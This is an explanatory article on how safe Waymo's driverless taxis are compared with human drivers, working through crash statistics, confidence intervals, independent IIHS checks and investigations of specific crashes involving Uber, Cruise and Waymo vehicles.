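Three is a small number, so chance could have changed it a good deal. If serious crashes happen at random at a steady rate, an average of 8.77 would produce three or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and an average of 0.62 would produce three or more only 2.5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the average therefore runs from 0.62 to 8.77 crashes. Dividing by 58 gives between 1% and 15% of the human figure, or a reduction of 85% to 99%. The same calculation for other kinds of crash gives:

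| Crash outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |

The intervals cover only random variation in Waymo's own crashes. They don't cover mistakes in the benchmark or crashes missing from the count.

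The serious-crash count also seems unchanged since the previous release. In June, Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer serious crashes over 220 million miles, or 47 fewer, which again implies about three actual crashes. The benchmark predicts about eight more over the next 51 million miles, but Waymo apparently added none. Delay may explain some of the difference, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only after it gets a police report and marks it "unknown" until then.

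### Building a human driver to compare with

Waymo bases its benchmark on police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where the company operates. The benchmark leaves out freeways and includes only passenger vehicles. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo's own crash rate is like a single driver's, so comparing it with one crash per 200 miles would make its cars look twice as dangerous as they are.

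The benchmark then adjusts for where Waymo drives. Suppose human drivers have 0.4 serious crashes per million miles downtown and 0.1 in the suburbs, and do a tenth of their driving downtown. Their average is 0.13. If Waymo does 60% of its driving downtown, the right comparison is

0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.28

which is more than twice the city average. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day in the same way, because the mileage data come only as yearly averages. People crash more often late at night, so this probably counts against Waymo if it does an unusual share of its driving then.

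For injuries of any severity, the benchmark also allows for crashes that people never report to the police. Waymo uses a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the benchmark would fall from 1,024 crashes to about 696, and the reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. When Waymo announced the figures, it said that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. That number is the difference between the estimated benchmark and Waymo's crash count, and it would be about 510 crashes without the correction.

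Waymo applies no such correction to serious injuries, which makes that comparison less favorable to its cars. But the way it counts those injuries favors its cars. It requests police reports only for crashes that it had already described to the federal regulator as serious or fatal, then counts those in which the police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death. The human figure includes every crash with such a police record. If Waymo called an injury moderate and the police called it incapacitating, the crash would be missing from Waymo's count.

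Any missing crashes probably don't change the main result. Three more would double the count and still leave a 90% reduction. Waymo would need to have missed about 40 serious crashes before chance could explain the difference from human drivers.

Minor damage is much harder to compare. Until June 2025, the regulator required driverless-car companies to report almost any contact, while human drivers often don't report a dented bumper. The regulator then raised the reporting threshold by different amounts for different kinds of crash. Waymo (2025) stopped comparing minor damage because no records of human drivers' crashes follow the same rule.

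### Checks from outside the company

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) took the federal crash reports for all highly automated cars from July 2021 to the end of 2024. Removing duplicates cut 1,692 records to 977 incidents. They then discarded incidents on private property, incidents with a human driving, and events that weren't really crashes, such as a parking barrier coming down on a car. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported 22% of them to the police.

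Waymo's driverless cars were in 64 of those crashes over about 50 million miles. That is 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same cities, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. For crashes with an injury, the reduction was 81%, close to the figure Waymo itself got with a quite different method. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did.

Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that judging whether someone would have called the police is subjective. They leaned towards including crashes, and in about a third of those they were sure about, the federal report showed no sign of police involvement. The study isn't fully independent, since Waymo wrote the crash descriptions and supplied the mileage. Nobody can do the same study for Waymo's competitors because, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains, companies have to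 report their crashes but not their miles.

The two analyses differ most in San Francisco. In the IIHS analysis by Teoh and colleagues, human drivers there have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 6.71 in Waymo's benchmark. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes would raise the IIHS figure only to about 1.9. The rest of the gap presumably comes mostly from geography, because the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, while Waymo's gives most weight to the dense streets where its taxis operate. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 90% below its benchmark but would be only about 64% below a human rate of 1.9. Waymo's choice of weighting is reasonable, but the estimated benefit in San Francisco depends heavily on it.

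The IIHS sample is too small to compare Waymo's cars reliably with human drivers on crashes with cyclists. Waymo's cars were in three of these crashes, a rate 19% higher than that of human drivers, but the interval runs from 62% lower to more than three times as high. Waymo's own, much larger sample has 9 crashes with injured cyclists, compared with 65 expected from the benchmark.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined who caused 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. Only one involved a moving Waymo running into someone when it might plausibly have been partly to blame. The crash descriptions also came from Waymo, so they are better evidence of the type of crash than of fault.

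### What the comparison leaves out

Some critics object to comparing driverless cars with the average human driver, because that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues point out that having fewer crashes than humans doesn't make a car "safe". Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. It also cites a 25-million-mile study with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than recent-model human-driven vehicles. Newer cars therefore explain very little of the difference, but the study doesn't isolate sober drivers.

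Empty cars explain some of the drop in injuries. About half of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS sample had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo responds that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set one off fell by the same 82%. That is good evidence of a drop in crashes in general, but it doesn't show how many injuries were avoided because the cars were empty.

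Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo is not in the Vision Zero toolbox* (2026) objects that cities with driverless taxis haven't become safer. In San Francisco, traffic injuries rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, and deaths rose from 26 to 27. The article gives the rise in injuries as 2.6%, but the counts give 0.4%. City totals are also a weak test of one company's crash rate. If driverless taxis replaced 2% of a city's driving and never crashed, they would prevent about 58 of 2,900 injuries, which is close to the typical random variation from year to year of about 54.

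Total crashes are more relevant than crash rates to whether the taxis make a city safer, because that depends on how much traffic they add. Waymo says it would have to increase overall mileage by more than 80% to cause a net rise in crashes. That isn't right if the trips are additional ones, because each new mile adds some risk. At 18% of the human injury rate, Waymo lowers the total only if every 100 miles its cars drive, including empty miles, replace more than 18 miles of human driving. This seems likely for a taxi service, but crash rates can't establish it.

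Quartz reports two further complaints, that the cars drive only on mapped urban roads and that too few evaluations are independent. Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. For example, a taxi that blocks an ambulance may delay treatment without touching anyone. Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something hits the Waymo. The rule is fair because police records treat human drivers the same way, but it leaves out harm that a badly placed car causes to others.

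### At least two deaths in 271 million miles

The American death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 per 100 million miles, gives

271.3 million × 1.09 / 100 million ≈ 3.0 deaths

for the distance Waymo has driven. Its cars have been in at least two fatal crashes over those miles. Teoh and colleagues found none up to the end of 2024. On 19 January 2025, there was a high-speed crash involving several vehicles in San Francisco, which the law firm page Hastings & Hastings' *Waymo (AV) accident statistics* lists as the first death connected with a Waymo.

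The other death was in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025. According to Waymo's federal report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a Waymo was slowing to turn right and giving way to a pedestrian when a motorcycle hit its rear corner. The rider fell into the next lane, where a car struck him and drove off. The Arizona Daily Star's *Data* (2026) found no other death in Waymo's federal reports between June 2025 and May 2026. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). That death happened after the data ended, in a city the comparison does not cover.

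Two deaths, when about three would be expected at the national average rate, do not show that Waymo's cars are safer than average. If their death rate matched the national average, there would still be about a 43% chance of two or fewer deaths. The cars have now driven almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but that figure assumes no deaths, and with two deaths the same test requires about 580 million miles.

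The national rate is also the wrong comparison. It is from 2013, and it mixes rural roads and freeways with city streets, and motorcycles and trucks with cars. It counts each death once, however many drivers were in the crash, while Waymo's record includes any fatal crash involving one of its cars.

Teoh and colleagues provide a better baseline. Human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways, were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's mileage would lead to about six involvements, twice as many as the national figure suggests. The chance of two or fewer would then be about 6%, and the 95% interval for Waymo's rate runs from 4% to 120% of the human rate. This evidence leans in Waymo's favour but is inconclusive, and one more death would raise the 6% to 15%.

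Even six may be an overestimate, because crashes on slow roads kill fewer people. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with about 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because, it says, it hasn't driven far enough. Its record on serious injuries is encouraging but only indirect evidence about its death rate, which is still unknown.

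### A pedestrian the software had no category for

Crash statistics contain very little information about what the cars calculate. The most useful evidence on that comes from detailed investigations of individual crashes. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, outside a crosswalk. The NTSB reconstructed what the software had done in its 2019 report.

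The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. At 44 mph it was about 110 metres away, with plenty of room to stop. But the software labelled her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, and switched labels several times. It used the label to predict her movement, generally predicting that a vehicle would follow its lane and an unknown object would stay still. Each time the label changed, the software also discarded her earlier positions, so it never used its clearest evidence, that she had been moving steadily across the road. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

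The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. It then did nothing for a second, because Uber had programmed a pause before any emergency braking to stop false alarms from making the car brake violently. The car hit her at 39 mph. If it had braked at 7 m/s² as soon as the software detected the danger, with about 22 metres left, it would have hit her at roughly 17 mph.

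The main failure was therefore that the model left out an event, so any collision risk calculated from the predicted paths would have been far too low, even if the arithmetic was accurate. The decision rule made the result worse by adding a pause before braking. A pause is a sensible response to frequent false alarms if something else can brake in the meantime, but Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking and was relying on the person in the driver's seat, who was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

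### A person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard, but she ended up underneath it. It then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet, according to Understanding AI.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes. In a report published in January 2024, they found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car therefore pulled over out of the traffic, when it should have stayed where it was. One of the cameras captured the woman's legs, but the software wasn't tracking her.

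Pulling over is a good rule after a minor side collision with another car. In this accident the rule worked as its designers intended, but a perception error gave it a false description of the collision, which made the estimated danger of moving far too low. The rule also let the car move without first establishing that nobody was underneath. The software should have allowed for the possibility that its description was wrong, and kept the car stopped while that uncertainty remained.

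Cruise recalled the software in its 950 cars. Its recall notice estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator that collects the crash reports, because its early reports had left out the dragging. Such omissions also affect the crash statistics, which depend on companies describing their own crashes fully.

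### Stopping in the wrong place

After a driverless car hits someone, neither always pulling over nor always staying put is safe. The right choice depends on where the person is, which the car has to estimate. In Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, a teenager opened the door of a Waymo travelling at 35 mph and got out. The car braked hard but rolled over his foot at 4 mph and stayed on it for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted it off. His foot wasn't broken. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have made its cars less likely to move after a crash because of what happened with Cruise in San Francisco.

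Another Waymo took a wrong turn onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025. It wasn't approved for freeways, so it stopped in the right-hand lane, just past the entrance ramp. Four vehicles drove around it, but the fifth swerved into a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two passengers complained of back pain. The decision rule failed because it treated stopping as the safe option wherever the car was. The crash wouldn't count in Waymo's comparison, since nothing touched the Waymo.

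A stop can also affect a whole fleet at once. In April 2026, driverless taxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go appeared to shut down all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. The confidence intervals for Waymo assume that crashes happen independently, so they don't account for a shutdown like this.

### School buses and a child behind an SUV

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its taxis had repeatedly driven past stopped buses, an episode covered in Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker*. A recall is a formal admission to the regulator that a product has a safety defect. The law requires a stop even when no child is in sight, so the taxis failed to apply a fixed rule that doesn't depend on estimating the probability of harm.

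These incidents don't appear in injury statistics until a car hits a child, but the fixed rule lets investigators identify the fault before then.

Waymo had also recalled about 1,200 cars in May 2025, after some had run into chains, gates and similar barriers. The cars were failing to recognise these obstacles, so the error came before any decision about risk.

A crash in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 may be the clearest test of a risk estimate. A child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school at drop-off time. A driverless Waymo braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before hitting the child, who had minor injuries. Waymo says the car slowed faster than a human driver could have. BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* (2026) reports that NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough for the setting, and that the NTSB is also investigating.

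Waymo's defence concerns what the car did once it could see the child. How fast it should have been going before then is a harder question. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a school zone with a 15 mph limit began about 40 feet away. Braking from 17 to 6 mph takes the same distance as braking from about 15.9 mph to a stop, because 17² − 6² ≈ 15.9². If the car had been going 15 mph, the same braking from the same point would therefore have stopped it before it reached the child.

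The software may have underestimated the probability of a child appearing from behind the SUV, or its model may have left out hidden children altogether. It may also have estimated the probability fairly but continued at 17 mph because its decision rule accepted too much risk. To tell which of these happened, an investigator would need the car's record of its predictions about what was behind the SUV. Neither the outcome alone nor a comparison with how quickly a human would have braked can distinguish them.

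This kind of calculation leaves out some injuries. In an earlier review of 45 serious Waymo crashes, Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* found three in which a passenger opened a door into someone's path. A planner that accounts only for the car's own movements would assign a parked taxi zero collision risk.

### What a low crash rate can hide

These failures are compatible with Waymo's statistics. Suppose a car states a risk of one in a million on each of a million passes. On 999,900 of them the true risk is one in ten million. On the other 100, a child is hidden behind a parked van and the true risk is one in 100. The fleet should expect

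999,900 × 0.0000001 + 100 × 0.01 ≈ 1.1 injuries

and the car's own figures add up to 1. The estimates look almost perfectly calibrated, yet they are too low by a factor of 10,000 in the only situations that matter much. A good total shows that the errors don't add up to many injuries on those roads. It can't show that the car knows which passes are dangerous.

Other people can also hide a driverless car's errors by avoiding a crash. Four drivers avoided the Waymo on US 101 before a fifth collided with it, and if the fifth had avoided it too, nobody would have filed a crash report.

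Crash investigations can't measure how often harm occurs, because investigators choose cases where something went wrong and don't see the thousands of similar moments that ended well. The Uber report proves that the software could ignore a person crossing the road, but it doesn't establish how often an Uber car would have killed someone. Uber's test programme had driven only a few million miles, far too few to measure a death rate.

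Cruise's recall estimate can be used to roughly compare the risk from a single fault with an overall crash rate. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is about 21 serious crashes per 100 million miles. If the Cruise fault seriously injured someone once in 10 million miles, it would add nearly half the human rate. If it did so once in 100 million miles, which is roughly Waymo's rate from all causes, it would add about a twentieth. The same horrifying accident could therefore involve a car that is hardly safer than a human driver or one that is much safer.

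Knowing the cause makes a repair much easier to check. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 million miles of ordinary driving without a recurrence, more than Waymo's entire record, to show that Cruise's fault now occurred less than once per 100 million miles. An engineer who has read the investigation can instead put a dummy under a car on a test track and see whether the car stays still.
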